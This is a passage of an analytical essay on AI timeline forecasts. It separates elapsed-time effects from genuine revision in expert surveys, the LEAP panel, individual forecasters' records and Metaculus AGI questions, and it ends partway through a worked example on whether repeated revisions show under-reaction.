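| New respondents, average of probabilities | 2061 | about 2060 | about −1 | +1.8 | about −3 |
| Same 49 people, median of fitted parameters | 2062 | 2076 | +14 | 0 to +0.2 | about +14 |

The elapsed-time effects are calculated from the published curves. In the first row, the 2016 curve gives a 2.0% chance of arrival by 2025, so it gives at most that chance to arrival before the 2019 survey. Even the full 2% would move the median by only 0.7 years. The second row uses the Weibull curve from the previous section, which puts more probability on the early years. On that curve, elapsed time alone moves the median by almost two years. But the averaging method also gave a later median in 2016, so the total change is different too.

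The revision therefore ranges from about two years later to three years earlier, and neither figure is evidence that people changed their minds. The first row corresponds to a drop of about three percentage points in probability. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the 2016 and 2019 curves.

The two surveys also asked about different events. The 2016 survey used the HLMI definition, which covers every task. The 2019 definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier standard, so researchers with unchanged views should have given an earlier date in 2019. But the new respondents were not told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could have made their dates later. Nobody knows how much these differences offset each other.

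Forecasts for the narrower milestones moved more. For 13 of 18 milestones, the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents had. The median date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034. The 2016 survey had asked when each milestone would be feasible, and the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. A milestone can't be achieved before it is feasible, so the new wording should have made the dates later, and so should the passage of time. The shift towards earlier dates is therefore a real difference between the two groups of respondents, though there were only about 37 forecasts per milestone on average and the shift was statistically significant on only some of the tests.

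### The same people three years later

For the panel, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 responses and could match 49 to a 2016 forecast. These people received the original definition again, along with the instruction about scientific activity, so the same people were answering the same question.

The panel's median date moved from 2062 to 2076. Elapsed time explains almost none of this shift, because the chance of HLMI arriving by 2025 was only 0.6% on their 2016 curve. Even if every panel member had a constant hazard rate, elapsed time would have moved the median by only 3.35 years, the typical gap between their two answers, leaving a revision of more than ten years. The panel's 2019 forecast puts the chance of arrival by 2062 at about 33%, down from 50% in 2016. This 17-point revision is as large as the highest estimate of the revision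 between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, but in the opposite direction.

With only 49 people, however, the result could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues ran two tests on the group's curves, and in each, a difference this large would arise about one time in ten if nothing had changed. They report that the shift is not statistically significant, so the 49 may or may not have changed their minds.

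Another reason for caution is that the curves draw on answers to two types of question. Of the 49 respondents, 27 gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other 22 gave probabilities for fixed years.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance (27 people) | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance (27 people) | 97 | 100 |
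| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years (22 people) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years (22 people) | 22% | 10% |

Among the 27, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2063 to 2060. The passage of time alone would have left that date unchanged or made it later, so the move reflects a revision towards earlier AI. The 22, by contrast, more than halved their probability of HLMI within 40 years. On their old answers, that probability should have risen slightly, to 23% or 24%, because the 40-year window had moved forward by three years. When the groups were tested separately, the 27 showed no significant change (p = 0.86), and the result for the 22 (p = 0.026) narrowly missed 0.025, the usual threshold for each of two tests. The panel's 14-year delay therefore comes largely from the 22, who were not asked to name a date.

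The panel also differs from the full 2016 sample it came from. Its members' median forecast in 2016 was already four years later. Of those who responded again, 14% had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not, and in both surveys researchers educated in Asia tended to give earlier dates. Surveying the same people again removes the effect of a changing mix of respondents, but the result applies only to the kind of people who respond both times.

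The panel and the cross-section again differed on milestones. Panel members who named years for fixed probabilities gave longer waits in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04), while the new respondents mostly gave earlier dates. The stricter wording could explain the longer waits, so they aren't firm evidence that panel members had become more doubtful.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the first question the panel has answered twice, between June and August 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

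In the repeated question, respondents forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, not a date, as the report's title might suggest. They divide their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

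A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Because these figures compare the same people, a change in who answered cannot explain the increases.

Elapsed time can't explain the rise either, since waiting can only lower the probability of reaching a level by a fixed year. All of the rise is therefore revision, and the true revision is slightly larger than the published change. This revision can't be converted into years, because a person might raise her expected level for 2040 without changing her view of when AGI will arrive.

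Most people's forecasts moved very little. The institute reports that 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. The average rose because of many small increases as well as the large ones. There was also a good deal of movement in both directions that the average doesn't show and a cross-section could not have shown.

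In 2026 LEAP also asked about AGI, but the institute reports no earlier answers to that question, so there is not yet a change to split between revised views and different respondents. The new answers will be a useful baseline. Experts forecast whether and when most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, meaning a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert puts the median date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

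The widely quoted 2050 is thus a conditional median, which leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057. This calculation treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast. If the experts answer again in 2027, elapsed time alone should move the unconditional median about half a year later.

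### Individuals and a small group with two published points

When one person publishes two forecasts, a change in respondents can't explain the difference between them. The records below include at least two points from each earlier forecast, which is enough to separate the effect of elapsed time from genuine revision reasonably well.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated when the computing power for transformative AI would become affordable, has published several points from her 2020 and 2022 forecasts. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project has done the same for his 2021 and 2022 forecasts. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on geopolitics and technology questions, gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100 (Samotsvety 2022), and revisited the subject four months later (Samotsvety 2023). Ryan Greenblatt gave two probabilities as of the start of 2025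 and two as of that August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

The carried-forward figures below are calculated as if each forecaster spread probability evenly from the forecast date to the first published point, and evenly between each published point and the next.

| Forecaster | Measure | Earlier forecast | Carried forward | New forecast | Revision |
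|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | 10% date | 2032 | 2033 | 2026 | 7 years earlier |
| | Median date | 2050 | 2051 | 2040 | 11 years earlier |
| | 60% date | 2064 | 2065 | 2050 | 15 years earlier |
| Lifland, 2021 to July 2022 | Probability by 2036 | 10% | 9% | 20% | +11 points |
| | Median date | 2060 | 2061 | 2050 | 11 years earlier |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 to January 2023 | Probability by September 2042 | 32% | 32% | about 51% | about +20 points |
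| | Probability by 2100 | 73% | 73% | 81% | +8 points |
| Greenblatt, January to August 2025 | Probability by start of 2029 | 25% | 22% to 25% | 15% | −7 to −10 points |
| | Probability by start of 2033 | 50% | 48% to 50% | 45% | −3 to −5 points |

Elapsed time explains only a small part of the change in every row except Greenblatt's. The revisions have different causes, not all of which are new evidence about AI.

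**Cotra.** An earlier section put her elapsed-time effect at about five months, assuming her curve kept climbing steeply past 2050. Her 60% date of 2064 shows that it flattened, so elapsed time would have moved her median by about a year. Other evidence also suggests that she gave the first two years a small probability. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which compares several forecasts, reports that in 2020 Cotra saw about an 8% chance that the necessary computing power would be within reach by 2030. Spread evenly over the decade, that is 1.6% for the first two years, close to the 1.7% used in the table.

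Cotra listed her reasons for the earlier dates roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning research, because AI would then improve itself quickly and automate the rest. This changed the question if the event is defined by AI's abilities. If it is defined by AI's effect on the world, the question stayed the same and Cotra changed her mind about what would produce that effect. We don't know how much of the 11 years came from each kind of change.

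Samotsvety's probability for 2042 rose by about 20 percentage points in four months, though the group described its earlier probabilities as "a bit lower". Its members had spent time with the latest systems and moved from base rates, such as the semi-informative priors described earlier, towards year-by-year reasoning about AI progress.

The definition had also changed. In 2022, AGI meant systems that transform the world as profoundly as cheap AI that could replace all human labour. In 2023, it meant a system that passes a demanding Turing test, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine and the competing humans are well informed and can consult experts. A system could pass such a test years before it transformed the economy.

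Eleven Samotsvety members forecast in 2022 and eight in 2023, although Samotsvety notes that the two groups were very similar. The lowest forecast in 2022 was 10% for the next 20 years, but in 2023 nobody gave less than 20%, even for the shorter period to 2030. The person who had said 10% must have left, changed their mind or read the new question as an easier one. Samotsvety published only the range of its members' forecasts in 2022, so readers can't tell which of these happened. In a group this small, one sceptic's absence can move the result by several points.

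Greenblatt forecast when AI would fully automate AI research and development. He had thought it plausible that by August 2025 AI systems would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person eight hours, but they had not reached that level. The length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical trend of every 210 days but slower than the very fast progress he had allowed for. Changing a forecast because this kind of precursor is missing counts as revision.

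Redwood Research's post mentions that his two dates were four and eight years away when he first gave them, but it does not list the passing of time among the reasons for the change. Time could still explain some of it. If he had spread his 25% evenly over the four years to 2029, he would have put about 4% on the first seven and a half months. Those months passing without full automation would then account for about three of the ten points he took off his 2029 probability and two of the five he took off his 2033 one. But he probably gave full automation much less than a 4% chance of arriving that soon, in which case nearly all of the change was revision.

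His argument about 2029 combines the two causes. He reasoned that the doubling time would have to fall to 96 days for AI to complete month-long tasks reliably by the start of 2028. The required pace depends on how far AI has come and how many days are left, so each month of ordinary progress makes the target harder to reach.

Greenblatt's record also shows that forecasters can be unsure what they once predicted. In August 2025 he recalled that his median that January had been the start of 2033. He later put that January median at the start of 2032, and said he had partly worked the figure out backwards from an earlier comment. The one-year difference is larger than any plausible elapsed-time effect over the period. He has since revised his expectations the other way. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), about software engineering, he wrote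 that he had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025 and now expected it to be a good deal faster.

### Records that contain only medians

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is the longest of these, but most of its entries give only one point on his probability distribution. In 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave it 40%. With a constant hazard rate, the passage of time alone would have lowered the 30% to about 28%, so he revised his forecast by about 12 percentage points, not the published ten. The medians sometimes quoted for those years, 2070 and 2050, are later guesses based on these probabilities. His next entry, from November 2020, is a median of 2030 for an AI "point of no return". That point could come before AGI, so the 20-year gap between the 2050 and 2030 medians may not all be revision.

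Kokotajlo's entries from 2021 onwards and Lifland's after 2022 are medians, so the split between elapsed time and genuine revision can only be a range. In the next table, one end of the range assumes that the forecaster gave AGI no chance of arriving in the elapsed years, and the other assumes a constant hazard rate. A year such as 2027 means the middle of that year.

| Forecaster | Median date | Total change | Elapsed-time effect | Revision |
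|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 to December 2022 | 2029 to 2027 | −2 years | 0 to +1.3 | −2 to −3.3 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 to January 2026 | 2027 to December 2030 | +3.5 years | 0 to +3.1 | +0.4 to +3.5 |
| Lifland, January 2024 to April 2025 | 2038 to 2031 | −7 years | 0 to +1.3 | −7 to −8.3 |
| Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031 to January 2035 | +3.5 years | 0 to +0.8 | +2.7 to +3.5 |

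The second and fourth rows show the same published change, but they should be read differently because the changes took different amounts of time. Lifland's median moved later by three and a half years in nine months, so most of that must be revision. Kokotajlo's took three years to move as far. His median put AGI about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026, so a constant hazard rate would explain nearly the whole change.

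Even the direction of Kokotajlo's revision over those three years is uncertain. The table's range does not cover a forecaster with a falling hazard rate. On the wide log-normal curve used in earlier sections, elapsed time alone would have moved his median more than five years later, so the published change would mean that he revised his forecast towards earlier AI by about two years. When the median is only a few years away, the elapsed years hold a large share of the forecaster's probability, so the shape of the curve matters much more than it does for a survey median decades away.

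Forecasts made between the first and the last can show revisions that largely cancel out. As explained earlier, Kokotajlo probably revised towards earlier AI while his median stayed at 2027, and then towards later AI during 2025. Comparing only his first and last forecasts would suggest that he had barely changed his mind.

Even when the same person makes both forecasts, a change between them doesn't show that new evidence caused it. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He later could not remember exactly why, but thought it was partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

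## How much of the movement in Metaculus AGI dates was elapsed time?

Elapsed time explains none of the largest movement, which came in 2022 and 2023, when the Metaculus community's median dates for AGI moved about 17 to 20 years earlier. Elapsed time alone could only have moved them later. Since then, the dates have been close enough to the present for elapsed time to shift them substantially. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for "weakly general" AI moved 1.35 years later. Elapsed time could account for half of that shift or slightly more than all of it, depending on how the community had spread its probability across possible dates.

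### What the two questions ask

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted the weak question on Metaculus on 18 January 2020. A single system must pass four tests. A newsletter post, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), lists them:

- pass a Turing test
- score at least 600 on the maths part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- do well on the Winograd Challenge, a set of language-comprehension problems
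- play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* without needing an excessive amount of training data

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* adds that the system must read the exam questions from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the game and be able to explain how it works. Four separate programs joined together would not count.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened on 23 August 2020 and sets harder tests, which Longterm Wiki lists as a Turing test, a robotics test, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and APPS (programming problems). The Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges try hard to expose the machine. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money betting site, the participants can also send each other images and audio.

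### How Metaculus builds the community forecast

Each user enters a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user, numbers these from oldest to newest, and combines them into one distribution. Each forecast's weight is e raised to the square root of its number, so newer forecasts count more. If 1,800 users have active forecasts, the newest 200 hold about 92% of the weight, and the newest 42 hold about 40%. The displayed median is therefore close to the view of the most recent forecasters.

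Old forecasts lose weight as newer ones arrive, but they rarely disappear. Users have been able to withdraw a forecast since the site's rewrite (Metaculus, 2025). By default, the site also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. Both AGI questions are due to close around 2200, so 10% of their lifetime is about 18 years. Under the default setting, a forecast from January 2020 would stay in the aggregate until 2038.

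If every user left their forecast alone for a year, the community median would not move, but the carried-forward median would be later. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that re-enters a user's previous forecast as a new one, with the higher weight that new forecasts get. A user who reaffirms a year-old set of dates has revised towards earlier AI if she had given AI some chance of arriving during that year, even though she may feel that she has not changed her mind.

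Metaculus's documentation says nothing about removing probability from dates that have passed, and its published forecasts indicate that it does not. In August 2025 the community still gave weakly general AI a 0.1% chance of having arrived before March 2020. That could be a quirk of the interface, but a list of AGI questions that Metaculus displayed in October 2026 gives stronger evidence. The lower quartile for weakly general AI, the date by which the community gave it a 25% chance of having arrived, was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. For a question about when a Manhattan-style AGI project will be launched, it was 10 July 2026. (The list may be a few months older than October, in which case only the July date had passed.)

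The displayed median counts probability on dates that have already passed. In October 2026 this was about 27% of the community's probability for weakly general AI. Removing it gives the conditional median, which assumes that such AI has not yet arrived. This is the date by which the displayed curve reaches 27% plus half of the remaining 73%, or about 64%. The curve reached 50% in September 2027 and 75% in November 2029, so it reached 64% some time in 2028.

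### The record since 2020

The table gives the medians, with the quartiles in brackets where they are available.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Chris_Leong's post, discussed below |
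| By July 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| By February 2025 | October 2027 (December 2025–March 2032) | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| By February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026–April 2038) | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025–May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 (November 2027–December 2041) | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026–June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
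| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) | Anthony's question page |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus's question list |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) | Metaculus |

Some of the dates in the first column are approximate. The Decoder's article dates the October 2042 median to "about a year ago", and Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted the article on 18 July 2023, so that forecast is from mid-2022 or a little earlier. The two forecasts marked "by February 2025" may have been made before that month, and their answers to the general question differ by more than two years.

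### The later drift of 2021

The median date for weak AGI moved some six years later, from 2036 in February 2021 to October 2042 by about mid-2022. If the two forecasts were 1.4 years apart, elapsed time alone would have moved the median 1.4 years later under a constant hazard rate. On the log-normal curves used in earlier sections, it would have moved the median 0.2 years later with a standard deviation of 1, and 1.7 years later with a standard deviation of 1.5. Most of the move therefore came from users revising their forecasts, by roughly five or six years.

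The general median also drifted later throughout 2021. In 2023, Gwern commented on a plot of the median's history and found this odd, because he remembered 2021 as a year of strong results for the idea that models keep improving as they get larger. One possible explanation is that different users were forecasting by the end of the year. We can't tell from the community median whether the same users moved their forecasts later or users with later forecasts joined.

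### The collapse of 2022 and 2023

The plot that Gwern was discussing appears under a post on the forum LessWrong. Chris_Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported on 24 March 2023 that the weak median was a little over two years away and the general median about ten. A commenter, Gabe M, then fitted a straight line to the general question's history and found that the forecast date had been falling by 5.5 years per calendar year. (His first attempt, with slightly different data, gave 6.5.)

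The figure of 5.5 is an average over a period in which the median first rose and then fell, so it understates how fast the median fell. Gabe M's line has that slope and would catch up with the calendar in October 2025, which puts it at about 2040 in March 2023, when the actual median was about 2033. When he used only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the slope steepened to 16 years per calendar year. By the same calculation, that second line was at about 2053 in January 2022 and 2033 in March 2023, which agrees with the median that Chris_Leong reported.

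Although the line falls by 16 years a year, users may not have revised their forecasts steadily. Another commenter, dsj, argued that the data would also fit one steep drop in early 2022 followed by little change. Gwern placed the turning point in December 2021, before the best-known AI releases of 2022, but dsj thought the forecasts were too noisy to identify a month. Either way, the median fell by about 20 years in about 15 months.

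Elapsed time partly offset this fall in the forecast dates. With a constant hazard rate, elapsed time alone would move the date one year later for each year that passed without AGI. A slope of −5.5 therefore implies that forecasters revised the date earlier by 6.5 years per year, and a slope of −16 implies 17 years per year.

| Question and period | Total change | Elapsed-time effect | Revision |
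|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, 2022 to mid-2023 | −17 years | 0 to +1 | −17 to −18 |
| General AI, January 2022 to March 2023, from the fitted line | −20 years | 0 to +1.2 | −20 to −21 |

The elapsed-time effects in the table range from nearly zero for the narrower log-normal curve to the full waiting time for a constant hazard rate. The choice of curve makes little difference here because both medians started more than 20 years away and only about a year passed. The revision is also larger than the one AI researchers made between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when their HLMI median moved 13 years earlier (about 14 after allowing for elapsed time), although the Metaculus forecasters were different people predicting different events.

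### The movement of 2025 and 2026

After the collapse, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. It was a little over two years ahead in March 2023, 1.6 years in August 2025 and 2.1 years in July 2026. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate and never revised it would produce the same pattern. Someone who looked only at the dates, which slipped from 2025 to 2028, might conclude that Metaculus users had become steadily more doubtful.

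The next table separates elapsed time from revision, starting from the August 2025 forecasts. It treats each displayed median as a forecast made on the assumption that AI had not yet arrived, which is only roughly true. All figures are in years.

| Question and end date | Total change | Elapsed time, constant hazard | Elapsed time, log-normal, s.d. 1 | Elapsed time, log-normal, s.d. 1.5 | Revision |
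|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, to July 2026 | +1.35 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.2 to +0.7 |
| General AI, to July 2026 | +0.25 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.3 | −1.1 to 0 |
| Weakly general AI, to October 2026 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 to −0.6 |
| General AI, to October 2026 | −1.7 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +1.8 | −3.5 to −2.0 |

For weakly general AI, even the direction of the revision between August 2025 and July 2026 depends on the assumed curve. The median was 1.63 years away in August 2025. 28% of the narrower log-normal curve's probability fell in the next 0.9 years, compared with 35% of the wider curve's. The wider curve also rose more slowly after the old median, so its carried-forward median is almost a year later than the narrower curve's. Users revised towards later AI if we assume a constant hazard rate or the narrower curve, but slightly towards earlier AI if we assume the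 wider one.

In August 2025 the upper quartile was 2.9 times as far away as the median. A log-normal curve would put it twice as far away with a standard deviation of 1, and 2.75 times as far with a standard deviation of 1.5. The wider curve therefore fits the later half of the forecast better, which is some evidence for a small revision towards earlier AI or none at all.

For general AI, the same comparison gives a ratio of 2.4, which falls between the two log-normal curves. The median moved only three months later in almost a year. Elapsed time alone should probably have moved it somewhat further, so users had probably revised their forecasts towards earlier AI by several months to a year, even though the median moved later.

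The share of movement due to elapsed time varied within the year. Between 31 August and 30 October 2025, the weak median moved later by half a year. Elapsed time accounts for about two months of that under either a constant hazard rate or the wider log-normal curve, so more than half was revision towards later AI. The general median moved later by almost a year over a slightly longer period, and at most three months of that was elapsed time. From October 2025 to July 2026, the weak median moved later by another ten months. Under a constant hazard rate, elapsed time would account for about nine months, so it could explain that movement on its own.

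Between July and October 2026, the weak median moved about a year earlier and the general median about two years earlier. Elapsed time alone would have moved them later, so all of that change was revision or a change in who was forecasting. The last two rows of the table show revisions towards earlier AI on all three curves, including for the weak question, even though its date was still several months later than in August 2025.

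The weak question's quartiles allow a check on this result that doesn't treat the displayed medians as conditional forecasts. We can remove the probability before late October 2026 from both the August 2025 curve and the October 2026 curve, and compare the medians of what remains:

- The August 2025 curve had put about 41% of its probability before late October 2026. Without it, the median falls in the second half of 2029 or slightly earlier.
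- The October 2026 curve had about 27% on dates that had passed. Without it, the median falls in the second half of 2028 or slightly earlier.

The exact size of the revision depends on how we fill in the curve between the quartiles, but straight lines and a log-normal shape both give a revision of about one year towards earlier AI. The displayed median had moved later by almost five months.

### Who was forecasting

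Recent forecasts get most of the weight in the Metaculus median, so a few hundred new users can move it without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus reported a record influx of users in early 2025. Over 17,000 people had registered for a contest it ran with the investment firm Bridgewater, and more than 3,000 had joined another run with Astral Codex Ten. Most came for other questions, but some may have forecast AGI too.

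Between a record made by February 2025 and one made in August, the general question's median moved from April 2030 to July 2032, and its number of forecasters rose by 242, from 1,499 to 1,741. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 242 newcomers would have had about 95% of the weight in the later median. Some earlier forecasters surely did update, so the newcomers' share was lower, but it could still have been large enough to produce the whole two-year move.

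From August 2025 to October 2026, the two questions each gained between 75 and 210 forecasters, based on the rounded totals that Metaculus displays, which is again enough to matter. An analyst with the individual forecasts could measure how much it mattered by comparing only the users who forecast in both periods, as a panel survey does.

The 20-year fall in 2022 and 2023 may also partly reflect new users who already expected AGI soon. Forecasts from the AI researcher surveys and from several individuals, including Cotra and Lifland, moved earlier at around the same time, so new users are unlikely to explain all of it.

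### How users read the criteria

The tests on the two lists have stayed much the same, but what they measure has changed as AI has improved. Longterm Wiki summarises an undated analysis from when the general median was mid-2030. The analysis found AI close to passing the language tests and further behind in robotics and coding. AI has since become far better at coding. The general date now probably depends more on robotics and the long Turing test, so a user who thinks general intelligence is getting closer could still move their date later because of a delay in robotics.

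A system might also pass the tests without being AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the general question will fall short of what the market's author would comfortably call AGI, though very little play money was at stake. A user who reads the list of tests literally can give an earlier date than one who treats it as shorthand for human-level AI, even if both expect the same progress.

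Forecasts on related questions are hard to reconcile. In March 2023, Christopher King pointed out in a comment on Chris_Leong's post that the community expected 42.6 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Yet the median date for general AI, which presumably comes before superintelligence, was about eight years after the median for weakly general AI. In October 2026, the expected gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months, while the medians for weakly general and general AI were 38 months apart. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and only 357 users had answered the superintelligence question. Still, the mismatch is a reason to doubt that users agree on what "weakly general" means.

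### When people disagree about whether AI has arrived

Carrying a forecast forward assumes that the forecaster knows AGI has not arrived. Some people would reject this assumption because they now say that AGI already exists. Others think that an existing system could pass Metaculus's tests but that nobody has run all of them on a single system. One test requires exploring every room of an old video game, and a laboratory has little commercial reason to try this with its latest model.

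Metaculus users forecast the date on which the criteria are met, but Metaculus may resolve the question later, once the evidence is conclusive. The event may therefore have happened while the question is still open. The probability that remains on past dates may come from users who haven't updated for years, or from users who believe that a system has already met the criteria.

The conditioning formula can allow for this doubt. As before, F(s) is the probability that the earlier forecast gave to arrival by the later day s. Write u for the chance that, if AI had arrived by then, it would still be unrecognised on day s. The forecaster can now rule out only the arrivals that people would have recognised, which had a probability of (1 − u)F(s). As long as the new median lies after s, it is the date on which:

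F(new median date) = ½ + ½(1 − u)F(s)

If u is zero, this is the formula used so far, and if u is one, she learns nothing from the absence of an announcement and the median stays where it was. For the weak question between August 2025 and July 2026, setting u to one half cuts the elapsed-time effect by more than half on all three curves, from 0.7–1.6 years to 0.3–0.6 years. The revision is then towards later AI on every curve, by 0.7 to 1.0 years. The result for that period therefore depends on how confident users were that AI had not arrived, as well as on how they had spread their probability across dates.

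Disagreement among users also changes what the community median means. Suppose users holding 30% of the weight are certain that weakly general AI already exists, and the rest are certain that it does not. The median is then the date by which the second group thinks there is a 20/70, or 29%, chance that it will have arrived. If more users join the first group, the median moves earlier even if nobody in the second group changes their forecast.

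Asking users first whether AI has already arrived would separate these two kinds of opinion, and is the same remedy suggested earlier for the surveys' narrower tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question instead asks when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute can poll the panelists to find out whether they agree, so forecasters know whether the event has happened. Metaculus administrators, by contrast, have to judge whether a system has met the criteria. If they find the evidence too unclear, they can resolve the question as "ambiguous", and Metaculus then scores none of the forecasts.

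## Do repeated shortenings show that forecasters update too slowly?

After the large revisions of 2022 and 2023, some people concluded that forecasters had been responding too slowly to progress in AI. Their argument goes like this:

1. A coherent forecaster cannot predict the direction of her next revision.
2. Forecasters have repeatedly revised their AI timelines towards earlier dates.
3. They therefore under-react, which means that they change their forecasts by less than the evidence warrants.

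If that is right, forecasters should find the trend in their revisions and move their forecasts straight to where it leads. The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes people giving this advice to someone who is slowly coming to take AI risk more seriously. It traces the advice to "conservation of expected evidence", another name for the rule that a coherent forecaster's expected revision is zero, and calls the advice an understandable mistake.

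The first premise is stronger than that rule. A coherent forecaster can often predict the direction of her next revision, as long as the possible revisions average out to zero. Suppose she gives AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and is 90% sure that next year's models will be good. If they are good, she will move to 32%, and if they disappoint, she will drop to 12%. The average is still 30%, but she is 90% sure she will move up. If she faced similar odds three years running, she would have a 73% chance of three upward revisions in a row. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related point about the risk of an AI catastrophe. He thinks getting steadily more worried is usually a red flag for someone who considers the risk small, but that some reasonable people should expect to become steadily more worried.

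Also, the rule applies to probabilities but not to medians. A coherent forecaster may expect their median to move earlier, and most published AI timelines are medians.

### Have the revisions all gone one way?

The second premise describes 2022 to 2024 well, but not the whole record. The four AI Impacts surveys give three revisions of the HLMI median, all towards earlier dates. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, and the first was small enough to be sampling error. The FAOL median first moved to a much later date, as did the forecasts of the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Metaculus users moved their forecasts later in 2021 and sharply earlier in 2022 and 2023, and have moved them in both directions since 2025.

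Individual forecasters show a similar pattern. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* plots the AGI dates given by people who have made several predictions. In 2023 and 2024, most moved to earlier dates. In 2025 and 2026, several moved to later ones, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only one person moved to an earlier date during 2025. These are raw dates, so some of the moves to later dates may reflect only elapsed time.

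The revisions of 2022 and 2023 are also less independent than they look, because researchers, Metaculus users and individual analysts were all following the same news. According to Asterisk, when the forecast date for "weakly general" AI moved earlier around April 2022, most Metaculus commenters attributed the change to Google's paper on its PaLM language model. The paper appeared to confirm that models keep improving when trained with more computing power. If a thousand forecasters revise their dates because of one paper, their revisions are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

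The choice of questions can also bias the results. Researchers studying repeated forecasts see only events that have not happened yet, which makes a rise in probability more striking. The carried-forward forecast already allows for this. No such correction exists for the opposite bias, which arises when people choose to study AI timelines because the dates have moved so much.

### Starting in the wrong place

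A forecaster can make a long run of revisions in one direction without under-reacting. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who starts with a mistaken probability and then updates correctly will, on average, move towards the probability she should have started with. A better-informed observer can predict this movement, although the forecaster herself cannot.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance that AI progress is fast. Every year brings a sign of either fast or slow progress, and the sign is right two-thirds of the time. A sign of fast progress should double the odds that progress is fast. One forecaster updates correctly, while the other under-reacts by raising that factor of two to a power below one, which is how Augenblick and Rabin model under-reaction. With a power of one half, she multiplies the odds by only 1.41. Three signs of fast progress then arrive in a row.

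| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Under-reaction | 10% | 14% | 18% | 24% |

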